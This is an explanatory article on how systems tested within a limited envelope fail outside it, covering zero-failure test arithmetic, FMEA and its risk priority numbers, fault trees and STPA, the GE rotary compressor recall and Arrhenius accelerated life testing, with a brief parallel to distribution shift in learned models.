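# Extrapolation failure in reliability engineering: systems that work inside their tested envelope and fail outside it

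## What a tested envelope is, and what tests inside it can show

Reliability engineering studies how long products keep working and how they fail. Much of its evidence comes from tests, and a test shows how a system behaves under the conditions of that test. An extrapolation failure happens when people rely on the result under other conditions and the system breaks down. Engineers have seen this in household appliances and spacecraft. Developers of AI systems face it too, since they measure performance on one set of cases and then use the system on another.

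Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions. The last clause matters most for this subject. Electropedia also defines reliability numerically, as the probability that an item performs as required between two points in time, again under given conditions. Reliability Analytics takes the wording "under stated conditions" from two American military documents. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress levels, the surrounding environment and the maintenance. The same pump therefore has one reliability in clean water with a yearly service and another in seawater with no service, so a reliability figure is incomplete without its conditions.

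### Design envelope, tested envelope, actual use

The design envelope is the range of conditions that engineers intend a system to handle. For automated driving systems, it is usually called the operational design domain. The tested envelope is the range of conditions, durations, sizes and uses over which someone has measured the system's performance. Both can differ from the conditions the system meets in use. For example, a manufacturer may specify a machine for temperatures down to −20 °C, test it only down to −5 °C, and sell it to a customer who leaves it outdoors at −30 °C.

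Test reports often show how specific a tested envelope is. Pauken, Kinsella and colleagues (2004) described the thermal tests of NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers tested each rover separately in a vacuum chamber three metres across, reproducing the warmest and coldest daily temperature cycles they expected on Mars. They filled the chamber with still nitrogen at about a hundredth of the Earth's atmospheric pressure and used no solar simulator. The tests covered the expected temperature range but not the effects of wind.

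*Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of how the US Department of Defense tests its equipment, describes a vehicle whose turret caused a much larger share of failures in operational testing than in developmental testing. Paul Ellner, of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Agency, presented the case to the study's panel. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and drew its power from the base, and contractor technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. In the later operational test, soldiers drove the vehicles, which ran on their own power, and the turret's share rose to 60.4%. These shares do not show how often the turret failed in either test, but the developmental test gave little sign that the turret would cause most of the failures in the operational test. According to the National Research Council, developmental tests often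 give optimistic estimates of reliability in operation, probably because the operators are highly trained, events are scripted, no enemy is represented and some functions are simulated.

Interpolation is prediction between measured conditions, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. The boundary is easy to find with one variable but harder to find with two or more, because a combination of values can be untested even when each value has been tested. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Testing Data Analysis Without a Known Physical Failure Model*, a software vendor's worked illustration, describes a device in which heat weakens the bond between layers of material and moisture then enters through the gap. The device does not fail this way in hot, dry air or in cool, moist air. An engineer who tested it only in those two conditions would see no such failures and would have covered the full range of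 both temperature and humidity, but hot, moist air would still lie outside the tested envelope.

The same reasoning applies to margin, the distance between the conditions expected in use and those at which the system is known or calculated to fail. A circuit board that runs at 60 °C and fails at 120 °C has a margin of 60 degrees, but that figure gives no information about humidity, voltage or age. In highly accelerated life testing, engineers raise the stress on a prototype well past normal levels to expose its weak points. The National Research Council notes that they typically raise only temperature and vibration, because the effects of humidity take a long time to assess. A board can therefore have wide margins for temperature and vibration but an unknown margin for humidity. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* states that inferring reliability from margin also requires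 assuming that unreliability comes from one identified, dominant failure mechanism (the process that produces the failure) and that the stress under test drives that mechanism.

### What a run without failures supports

Tests inside the envelope can still support quite exact claims. The simplest concerns a system that has passed every trial so far. Suppose that each trial succeeds with the same probability R, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the tester chooses n so large that a system with reliability of exactly R would get through all n trials with a probability of no more than 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

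n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005. The quotient is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. The 95% describes the procedure: a system that fails once in a hundred uses, or more often, would pass such a test at most one time in twenty.

Weaker claims need fewer trials. Jose (2023) gives 22 trials for 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and 59 for 95% at 95%. Strong claims soon require impractically many trials, because at 95% confidence the number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to autonomous cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no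 worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

All of this assumes that R stays the same from trial to trial and from the trials to actual use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defended the RAND calculation against a critic but conceded that it is normally wrong to assume that neither the system nor its use changes. He thinks the calculation is still worth doing because it shows whether a claim would hold up in the best possible case, and many claims would not. He prefers to ask how much a run of safe operation should add to people's prior confidence. In commercial aviation, where he and Bev Littlewood examined a target probability of one accident in a billion hours in 1993, the limited operation before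 certification added almost nothing to that confidence.

A small calculation shows what happens when the assumption fails. Take the system that has passed 299 trials, so that the bound on its failure rate is 1%. Now suppose that 2% of its uses in the field fall outside the tested envelope, and that half of those fail. The bound on overall failure becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 0.98% + 1% = 1.98%

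or about twice what the test supported. More testing of the same kind hardly helps:

| Trials inside the envelope, none failing | Bound on failure inside the envelope | Bound on failure over all uses |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 1.98% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

After nearly 30,000 trials without a failure, the tester would report a failure rate of at most one in ten thousand, but users would see failures about a hundred times as often. Further trials inside the envelope would never reveal the discrepancy, because they would not include the uses that fail. If the tester had instead drawn 299 trials at random from actual use, about six would have fallen outside the envelope, and the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been 95%. Before a system goes into service, however, there is usually no actual use to draw from.

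### How extrapolation goes wrong

Engineers still extrapolate, because they can seldom wait ten years to learn whether a product lasts that long. They fit a curve to their results and extend it, which can fail if the curve has the wrong shape. For example, a bearing's wear, in hundredths of a millimetre, might measure 1.05 after one month, 2.21 after two and 3.50 after three, on a gauge accurate to 0.1. A straight line of 1.15 a month fits every reading to within the gauge's error, and so does the exponential curve 10(e^(0.1t) − 1), where t is the time in months. At two years, the line predicts a wear of about 28 and the exponential about 100. An engineer has to choose between them on grounds other than these three readings.

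There may be good grounds for extrapolating beyond the tested envelope. An established physical law for the process is a much better basis than a line that happens to fit. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) examines tests in which engineers raise temperature or load to bring failures on sooner, then use the results to predict failures in ordinary use. According to the paper, a physical model, or an empirical one backed by experience, typically justifies the extrapolation, "correctly or incorrectly". Engineers usually can't check whether the justification is correct, because there is typically no useful diagnostic information at stress levels close to those of ordinary use.

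Extrapolation can also fail because a different failure mechanism takes over. A curve that describes the old mechanism perfectly may then be useless. Water warmed from 20 °C to 90 °C gives a smooth series of measurements, none of which shows that it will boil at 100 °C. The problem can arise when extrapolating from mild tests to harsh use or from harsh tests to mild use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* therefore requires an accelerated test to produce the same kind of failure as the field does, and warns that high stress can cause failures that would never occur in service. More precise data may expose a wrong curve, but data from before a new mechanism sets in may hold no trace of it. In that case, only knowledge of how the system works, or a test under the new conditions, will help.

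For learned models, which are programs fitted to examples, the corresponding problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Suppose a firm trains a model to predict delivery times from its summer records. In autumn, wetter roads slightly change the relation between distance and time, so the model's predictions are off. In January, snow closes a mountain pass, causing delays of a kind that the records don't contain. Testing the model on summer deliveries kept out of the training data would reveal neither problem.

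The mildest kind of shift changes only the proportions of familiar cases, and analysts can adjust for it by reweighting the test results. Ellner described this method for vehicles to the National Research Council's panel. If 10% of the test runs were on rough terrain but 80% of the expected missions will be, the analyst can weight the terrain-related failures as though rough terrain had made up 80% of the test. For the vehicle with the turret, weighting by the expected pattern of use raised the turret's share of the failure rate from 8% to 23.9%, still far below the 60.4% of the operational test. Reweighting can't correct for rough terrain if the test included none. With learned models, it is also harder to know which cases are new. An engineer can usually name the variables that bound a machine's envelope, but nobody has a complete list for a model that takes in photographs or free text.

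### Outside the envelope: the Opportunity rover

A system's behaviour outside its tested envelope is unknown, and it may turn out better than anyone expected. Opportunity, one of the two rovers from the chamber tests, is the best-known example. JPL, which ran the mission, reports in *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019) that engineers designed the rover to last 90 Martian days and travel 1,000 metres. It landed on 24 January 2004, drove more than 45 kilometres, and sent its last signal on 10 June 2018. JPL says it lasted 60 times its life expectancy, though counting only up to the last signal gives about 5,110 Martian days, or 57 times.

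Opportunity outlasted its design life partly because its hardware had margin. NASA Tech Briefs (2012) reports that JPL chose electronic packages and sensors for its rovers to survive three times the number of daily temperature cycles expected over the life of the hardware. For 90 days on the surface, that put the tested envelope at about 270 cycles, which is only about a twentieth of what Opportunity went through.

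The rover's longer life depended on wind clearing dust from its solar panels, but the engineers had expected the dust to build up and gradually cut its power. John Callas, the project manager, told The Christian Science Monitor's *The little rover that could?* (2014) that his team had sized the panels for at least 90 days and had thought wind would not clear them, because the dust might cling by static electricity. Wind cleared them repeatedly, and *How NASA's Opportunity Mars Rover Lived So Long* reports that by 2019 Callas described the cleaning as seasonal and pretty reliable. The dust forecast was also an extrapolation, and it was too pessimistic. Nobody could have known that in 2004, and the tests would have supported a promise of 5,000 days no better than a prediction of failure on day 91.

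Dust nevertheless ended Opportunity's mission. JPL's *Mars Rover Mission Comes to an End, But Science, Legacy Live on* gives the usual atmospheric opacity at the rover's location as 0.5, with higher values meaning less sunlight. The opacity reached 10.8 during the storm that covered the planet in the summer of 2018.

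## How failure mode and effects analysis works

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lets engineers look for failures before they have anything to test. A team goes through a design part by part or function by function, lists the ways each could fail, and records the causes, effects, existing safeguards and a priority in a table. Each row describes one failure with one cause. A row needs no test data, so the team can write one for conditions outside the tested envelope.

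### Origins and current standards

Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, trace the method to MIL-P-1629, a procedure the American armed forces issued in 1949. Its best-known successor is MIL-STD-1629A, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Criticality analysis is an added step in which the team ranks each failure mode by its combined severity and probability. The department admitted in the foreword that the analysis had done little to improve designs, mainly because people carried it out too late and separately from the designers.

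The Department of Defense withdrew MIL-STD-1629A in August 1998, and civilian bodies now publish the main standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission published an edition of IEC 60812 in 2018. Two car-industry associations, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint handbook in 2019. The newest standard is SAE1025, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), from SAE, an international society of engineers. According to Younus and colleagues, analysts using IEC 60812 start from components and trace each failure upwards, while those using the car-industry handbook start from the whole system and work down. The standards have also widened in scope. MIL-STD-1629A explicitly excluded software, whereas SAE1025 covers it along with design, manufacturing and maintenance.

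### Filling in a row

Suppose a manufacturer has tested a battery-powered smoke alarm between 4 and 38 °C, and a customer hangs it in an unheated garage where winter nights reach −15 °C.

The team starts with the product's function, because a failure means the product doesn't do what it should. The alarm should sound its horn when smoke reaches the sensor, loudly enough to wake people in the house, and stay quiet otherwise. The team derives the failure modes from this function: the horn may stay silent in smoke, sound too faintly, sound too late, or go off when there is no fire.

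The team then writes down the effects of each failure mode. The Department of Defense distinguishes the local effect, the effect at the next level up, and the end effect. For a silent horn, these are an alarm that gives no signal, a house without a warning, and a family that sleeps through a fire.

The next step is to identify the cause. A battery's reactions slow in the cold, so its voltage sags when the horn draws current. The same event can be a failure mode or a cause, depending on the level of the analysis. A sagging voltage is a failure mode of the battery and a cause of failure in the alarm. Younus and colleagues reproduce a sample row from the car-industry handbook for the motor of an electric window. A part that holds the motor's brushes bends, so the switching mechanism intermittently connects the wrong coils and the motor turns too slowly and weakly. The handbook gives that effect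 a severity of 6 out of 10.

The team also records the current controls, which are the steps the maker already takes to prevent the failure or to find it before sale. For the smoke alarm, these are a battery specification and the test in the temperature chamber.

The team then assigns three ratings from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to produce the failure, and detection measures how likely the existing controls are to miss it. The silent alarm gets 10 for severity because people may die. It gets 4 for occurrence because the team expects few alarms to hang in the cold with weak batteries. It gets 7 for detection because the chamber test stops at 4 °C, although voltage readings near that temperature might hint at the problem. The risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, in this case 280.

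The team rates false alarms from damp air and car exhaust the same way. They are a nuisance (4), happen often (9), and will seldom show up in a chamber of clean, dry air (8). The product is 288.

Finally, the team chooses an action, names someone to carry it out, and rates the row again afterwards. Suppose the maker switches to a battery that holds its voltage in the cold and confirms this with tests at −20 °C. Severity stays at 10, since a silent alarm is as dangerous as before, but occurrence might fall to 2 and detection to 3.

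| Failure mode and cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, from damp air and exhaust | 4 | 9 | 8 | 288 |
| Silent, because the battery sags in the cold | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Silent, after the new battery and cold tests | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

A team that works down the first two rows in order will deal with the nuisance before the danger to life. Real analyses produce similar rankings. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes one from a British lung radiotherapy centre. The top item was giving patients breathing coaching they did not need, which enlarges the area that receives radiation. It had a severity of 5 and scored 400, while overriding a failed dose check had a severity of 9 and scored 360.

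The ratings are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The numbers are therefore partly arbitrary, and so is the ranking produced by multiplying them. If the smoke alarm team had numbered its top severity grade 11 instead of 10, the order of the grades would be the same, but the silent alarm would score 11 × 4 × 7 = 308 and move ahead of the false alarms.

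Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe several further problems that the engineer J. B. Bowles identified. The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 values are possible. The three highest are 1,000, 900 and 810, so equal gaps in the score don't correspond to equal steps in the ratings. Very different failures can share a score. For example, 24 combinations of ratings give 120. The effect of a small change also depends on the other ratings. A failure with a severity of 3 and other ratings of 8 and 8 scores 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other ratings of 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second.

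The car-industry handbook replaces the product of the three ratings with a lookup table that gives each combination a high, medium or low "action priority". The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. For a high-priority row, the team must improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are adequate. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 10, 4 and 3 have the same product, 120, as ratings of 4, 5 and 6, but the table gives the first combination high priority and the second low.

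This removes the faulty arithmetic, and a severe failure can no longer be overlooked because its product is low. However, it does not show which smoke alarm failure to address first, because the silent alarm and the false alarms both get a high priority. The table also uses the same ratings as before, so a wrong occurrence rating can still produce a wrong priority.

### Probabilities in place of ratings

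Multiplying is valid when the numbers are real quantities. If a part fails on one mission in a hundred, and half of those failures destroy the vehicle, the part destroys the vehicle on one mission in two hundred. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) urged NASA to calculate risk this way.

NASA had asked the Council to audit its safety reviews after the Challenger accident of 1986. NASA's analysts classified each shuttle part by the worst effect of its failure. A part whose failure could cause the loss of life or the vehicle was rated Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. These parts went on a Critical Items List, and NASA had to waive its own policy and write a rationale to fly with them. The Council found that the rationales were used to justify the existing design, and that NASA's reviewers made little effort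 to change designs to prevent failures. The booster seal that failed on Challenger already had the top rating, Criticality 1.

A classification by worst effect gives no indication of how likely that effect is. The Council illustrated this with three invented items:

| Item and rating | Chance that the main part fails | Chance that the backup then fails | Chance that the worst effect follows | Chance of losing lives or the vehicle |
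|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Criticality 1, no backup) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 2 (Criticality 1R) | 0.001 | 0.001999 | 0.1 | 0.0000001999 |
| 3 (Criticality 1R) | 0.01 | 0.0595 | 1 | 0.000595 |

The last column is the product of the three before it. Item 3 has a backup and therefore the milder classification, but it carries about 60 times the risk of item 1. Its backup is the reason that the second figure is as high as it is. Crews check the backup only every third flight, and the Council put the chance that it is available at 0.99. If it is available, it still fails 5% of the time. The chance of having no working backup is therefore

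0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.0595

(The Council's printed table has 0.0505 here, but its final figure for the item is based on 0.0595.) Item 3's main part also fails ten times as often as item 1's, and a complete failure always leads to the worst effect.

The Council made a related complaint about words such as "likely" and "unlikely", which NASA used in a new method for ranking the list. "Very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a million in one column and one in a hundred in another, so two engineers could give the same probability different labels. The words also didn't show whether a failure that was likely to occur but unlikely to have the worst effect was riskier than one that was unlikely to occur but likely to have that effect. With the Council's figures, the probability of the worst effect is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the first failure and 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005 for the second, so the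 first is 20 times as risky.

The Council asked for scales with defined values. For the failure of a main part, "very likely" would centre on one in ten and "very unlikely" on one in ten million. It also wanted a written justification for each probability and, where possible, confidence limits. It accepted that engineers would have to use judgement to estimate some figures. An estimate of how often the smoke alarm's battery fails at −15 °C would still be a guess, but others could check it against a test.

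### How far teams agree

If the method measures reliably, two competent teams should reach similar results. Researchers have tested this mainly in hospitals. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics for which laboratories measure the level in the patient's blood. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in one English National Health Service trust. Each team included members of several professions, and both divided the process into the same five major steps.

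Two teams analysing the same process each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 of the 83 different failures they named appeared on both lists. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, a summary for laboratory staff, reports that one team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and that the teams disagreed on the five most serious failures. One comparison can't establish how much overlap is typical, but it does show that a careful analysis by one team can leave out most of what another would list.

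Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Hospital staff report only a small share of incidents, so the reports can't show how often each failure occurs, but they do show that omitted doses had already happened in the teams' own hospitals.

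Even people looking at the same list disagree about the ratings. For half of the 34 failures at the radiotherapy centre, individual ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. Raising the silent alarm's detection rating by one point, from 7 to 8, gives it a score of 320, which is enough to change the order of the two smoke alarm failures. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared averaging a team's individual scores with agreeing on a score through discussion, and found that the two methods produced different priorities for the same failures. They favoured discussion because it brings out the reasons for disagreement, though the single agreed score doesn't show how much people disagreed.

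In the newest hospital study, *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), teams of three to six people analysed eight processes in a Finnish children's department. The teams found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions, and the researchers judged the method suitable. The study does not show whether the method gives consistent results, because only one team analysed each process and its members agreed on every rating before recording it. Staff had proposed 19 topics but dropped seven because nobody had time.

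A common complaint about failure mode and effects analysis is that it takes too much time. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) reviewed published hospital studies and found that an analysis took an average of eight 90-minute meetings with eight participants, or 96 hours of staff time. They recommended that colleagues continue to map processes and discuss what could go wrong, but stop relying on the scores to set priorities. Their conclusion concerns hospitals, where people do most of the work and failure rates are hard to measure. Experienced engineers with good records of how a part has failed may rate it more consistently, though the objection to multiplying ordinal ratings still applies.

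### Writing a row for an untested condition

An FMEA covers only failures that someone has thought of, under conditions that the team has agreed to consider. MIL-STD-1629A requires the team to document its ground rules and assumptions, if possible before starting the analysis. If the smoke alarm team writes "indoors, between 4 and 38 °C", it can follow the procedure perfectly and never consider the cold garage. Younus and colleagues add that the method becomes speculative for new technology with no history of failure. A learned model also has no parts list for the team to work through.

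The ratings depend on the same assumptions. An occurrence rating of 4 may rest on complaints about alarms in heated hallways. The detection rating of 7 gives some credit to a chamber test that never goes below 4 °C. A row for the garage should therefore state the condition, compare it with the tested envelope, and separate measurements from assumptions:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Sound the horn when smoke reaches the sensor |
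| Condition of use | Unheated garage, down to −15 °C |
| Tested envelope | 4 to 38 °C |
| Failure mode | Horn stays silent |
| Cause | Battery voltage sags in the cold |
| End effect | Family sleeps through a fire |
| Current control | None below 4 °C |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 4, assumed from use in heated rooms; no measurements below 4 °C |
| Detection | 10, because no existing test covers the condition |
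| Risk priority number | 400, provisional |
| Action | Test alarms with partly used batteries at −15 °C; until then, warn customers not to install the alarm below 4 °C |

The silent alarm now outranks the false alarms because the team no longer counts a test that could not have found the problem. The 400 is still uncertain: if the occurrence rating could be anything from 1 to 10, the product could be anything from 100 to 1,000. Narrowing that range will take a test rather than more discussion. If 59 alarms all sound at −15 °C, the maker can claim 95% reliability with 95% confidence, but only for that temperature and battery state.

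Writing a row for each failure mode under each untested condition takes time. A product with 50 failure modes and four untested conditions would need 200 extra rows, so the team has to select the ones that matter. It can start by comparing the tested envelope with the places where customers use the product. Customer complaints and installers' photographs may show, for example, that the product is used in unheated garages, which the designers never considered.

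### Fault trees and STPA

The method is also poorly suited to combinations of failures. Fifty failure modes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many for a team to write a row for each. In fault tree analysis, the analyst instead starts with one unwanted event, such as "no alarm sounds in the garage", and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR.

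Suppose the garage has two alarms and each fails to sound in one fire out of a hundred. The unwanted event occurs only if the first AND the second fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. If both alarms have the same kind of battery and cold is the main cause of failure, they will tend to fail on the same nights, and the probability may be close to one in a hundred. A fault tree shows the analyst where to look for a shared cause, but the analyst still has to recognize that cold could be one.

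A product can also cause harm when none of its parts has failed. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe interactions among working parts and the people who operate them. In the garage, car exhaust keeps setting off the alarm. The sensor responds to particles as designed, and the horn works. The owner tires of the noise and removes the battery, and a month later there is a fire. The FMEA team had rated false alarms 4 for severity because it considered them a nuisance.

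An STPA analyst begins with the loss to be prevented, here a death in a fire. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller uses. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Removing the battery is dangerous if the owner does not put it back, which suggests adding a button that silences the alarm for ten minutes. STPA assigns no probabilities, so it does not estimate how often owners remove batteries. An analyst who does not know that people hang the alarm in cold garages may miss the battery's sagging voltage, and so may an FMEA team.

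## The General Electric refrigerator compressor: a life test that stopped too soon

In the early 1980s, General Electric was losing refrigerator sales to competitors. Its compressors, the pumps that circulate coolant through a refrigerator, still used a piston moving back and forth. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, a talk by the Iowa State University statistician Meeker (2016), says that GE designed, tested and began to produce a cheaper rotary compressor between 1983 and 1986. The company stopped its accelerated testing after one year with no failures. By 1987, more than a million of the new compressors were in service. The first failure came after a year and a half, and Meeker says that virtually all of them would eventually have failed early. GE replaced every compressor it could find, at a total cost of more than $450 million, or roughly $450 each.

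In *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, a history of the company, Wise (2024) blames both cost-cutting and haste. A designer adapting a rotary compressor from an air conditioner found a way to make a key part from a cheaper metal. Under pressure from senior managers, GE rushed the reliability tests. The part then began to fail in customers' homes. Wise dates this to 1989, whereas Meeker's dates suggest 1987 or 1988. Neither explains how the part failed.

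The compressor was also hard to make. It needed powder-metal parts, which the company had never made before, according to Priest and Sanchez's textbook chapter on testing, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article by O'Boyle. *Cold Competition*, a Harvard Business Review article by Magaziner and Patinkin (1989), praised the project as an example of how investment could keep jobs in the United States, but noted that nobody had ever mass-produced anything to such fine tolerances.

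### What a year without failures covered

A refrigerator compressor runs for about 4,000 hours a year, or 60,000 hours in 15 years, according to *Compressor Reliability*, an article in the trade paper ACHR News. A year of nonstop running is 8,760 hours, or a little over two years of kitchen use. For a one-year test to represent 15 years of use, each hour of testing would also have to age the compressor about seven times as much as an hour of running in a kitchen.

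If a compressor runs for 4,000 hours a year, the first one to fail in a home had run for about 6,000 hours, less than it would in a year of non-stop testing. The test may have missed such early failures because it included too few compressors. If GE had tested 299 without a failure, it could have used the zero-failure formula to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 early failures in a million compressors. Or kitchens may have exposed the compressors to something that the test did not, such as frequent stops and starts.

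A low failure rate in the first year also says little about later years if the product wears out. Engineers often describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, which has a shape parameter, β. When β is 1, a working product is as likely to fail in its tenth year as in its first. When β is higher, the risk rises with age. If 1% of the products fail in the first year, the share still working after t years is 0.99 raised to the power t^β. The shares that have failed are then:

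| Shape parameter β | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| 3 (rapid wear-out) | 1% | 71.5% | over 99.9% |

Nearly every product in the bottom row fails within ten years, but a small sample tested for the equivalent of one year of use would probably show no failures.

Even a few failures may not be enough to determine the shape parameter, β. Meeker gives the example of 1,703 bearing cages, the frames that hold a bearing's balls or rollers apart. Six had failed, and the oldest cage had run for 2,220 hours. The specification allowed 10% to fail by 8,000 hours. Meeker fitted the data with several assumed values of β. With β at 1.5, his fit implies that 10% would fail by about 6,500 hours, and with β at 3, by about 2,600. He advises analysts in this position to draw on past experience or knowledge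 of the failure mechanism. GE's test produced no failures, so GE had even less data for estimating β.

### Making failures come sooner

In an accelerated life test, engineers make a product age faster than it would in ordinary use. The simplest way is to use it more often. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* gives the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, the median falls to about ten months, if the bearing still lasts the same number of loads.

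That condition doesn't always hold. A toaster that runs again before it has cooled gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, which can change the number of cycles it survives. Some copier parts last for more cycles when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overstate how many copies they can make in an ordinary office. A refrigerator compressor already runs almost half the time, so running it continuously speeds up the test only about twofold.

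To go further, engineers raise the stress, for example by increasing the temperature, humidity, voltage or load. Heat speeds up many chemical reactions, and the usual formula for its effect is the Arrhenius equation, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius. Dividing the reaction rate at the test temperature by the rate in ordinary use gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

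The symbols have the following meanings:

- AF is the number of hours of ordinary use that one hour of testing represents.
- exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.
- E is the activation energy, in electronvolts (eV). For a simple reaction, this is the minimum energy needed for the reaction to occur.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy.
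- T_use and T_test are the temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

Suppose engineers test an electronic part at 125 °C, or 398.15 K, and customers use it at 55 °C, or 328.15 K. For a failure mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the calculation is

(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15) = 4.35

and e raised to the power 4.35 is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years of continuous running. With an activation energy of 0.3 eV, the factor is only about 6.5, and the same test represents about 6,500 hours, or nine months. Heat does less to speed up a reaction with a low activation energy, because that reaction already runs comparatively fast when cool.

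### How the wrong mechanism can dominate a test

Most products can fail in more than one way, and a single test speeds up each mechanism by a different amount. Suppose the electronic part has both of these mechanisms. At 125 °C, the 0.7 eV mechanism destroys it after 2,000 hours and the 0.3 eV mechanism would destroy it after 3,000. At 55 °C, the order is reversed:

| Mechanism | Time to failure at 125 °C | Acceleration factor | Time to failure at 55 °C |
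|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 2,000 hours | 78 | about 155,000 hours (18 years) |
| 0.3 eV | 3,000 hours | 6.5 | about 19,000 hours (2.2 years) |

A 1,000-hour test would show no failures. An engineer who assumed 0.7 eV throughout would predict a life of almost nine years, but customers' parts would fail after about two. Running the test until every part had failed would not reveal the problem, because the 0.7 eV mechanism would destroy each part before the 0.3 eV mechanism could. The engineer would have to recognize that the 0.3 eV mechanism existed and test for it separately.

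This example shows how a product can pass a demanding test and still fail early, but it doesn't reconstruct GE's test. The Arrhenius equation describes chemical reactions, while a moving metal part may fail through wear, which also depends on load and lubrication.

### Pitfalls in extrapolating from the results

In *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that predictions from accelerated tests raise "serious concerns" because they rely on extrapolation. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, by the same two statisticians, describes several dangers, including differing acceleration factors and uncertainty about the activation energy. In one example, engineers planned to test a glued power component at 120 °C that would operate at 50 °C. Experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, which gives an acceleration factor between 12.9 and 46.4. A 1,000-hour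 test could represent anywhere from a year and a half to more than five years of continuous use.

Very high stress can also produce new kinds of failure. In a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two current levels, a new failure mode appeared at the highest temperature and current, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes. Including those results produced physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in ordinary use, and the statisticians left that setting out of their model.

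A more complicated formula can make extrapolation worse. In an analysis of related data, adding a term for the combined effect of temperature and current improved the fit at the high test levels. But when extended to ordinary use, the formula predicted that the devices would fail sooner under mild conditions than under harsh ones. Escobar and Meeker generally prefer simple formulas with the right shape.

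### When extrapolation is justified

Escobar and Meeker prefer to justify extrapolation with physical or chemical knowledge of the failure mechanism rather than with experience alone. A formula for the slowest step in the mechanism can be adequate if that step controls the speed of the whole process. They also advise engineers to keep the extrapolation as short as possible and to check how much the prediction changes under different assumptions.

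Urgency does not justify relying on an inadequate accelerated test. The reliability engineer R. A. Evans argued in 1977 that such a test may be "the only game in town" and still not be good enough. In 1991, he called acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as imaginary, supported by "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By his rule of thumb, the factor of 78 in the example above would need unusually strong evidence.

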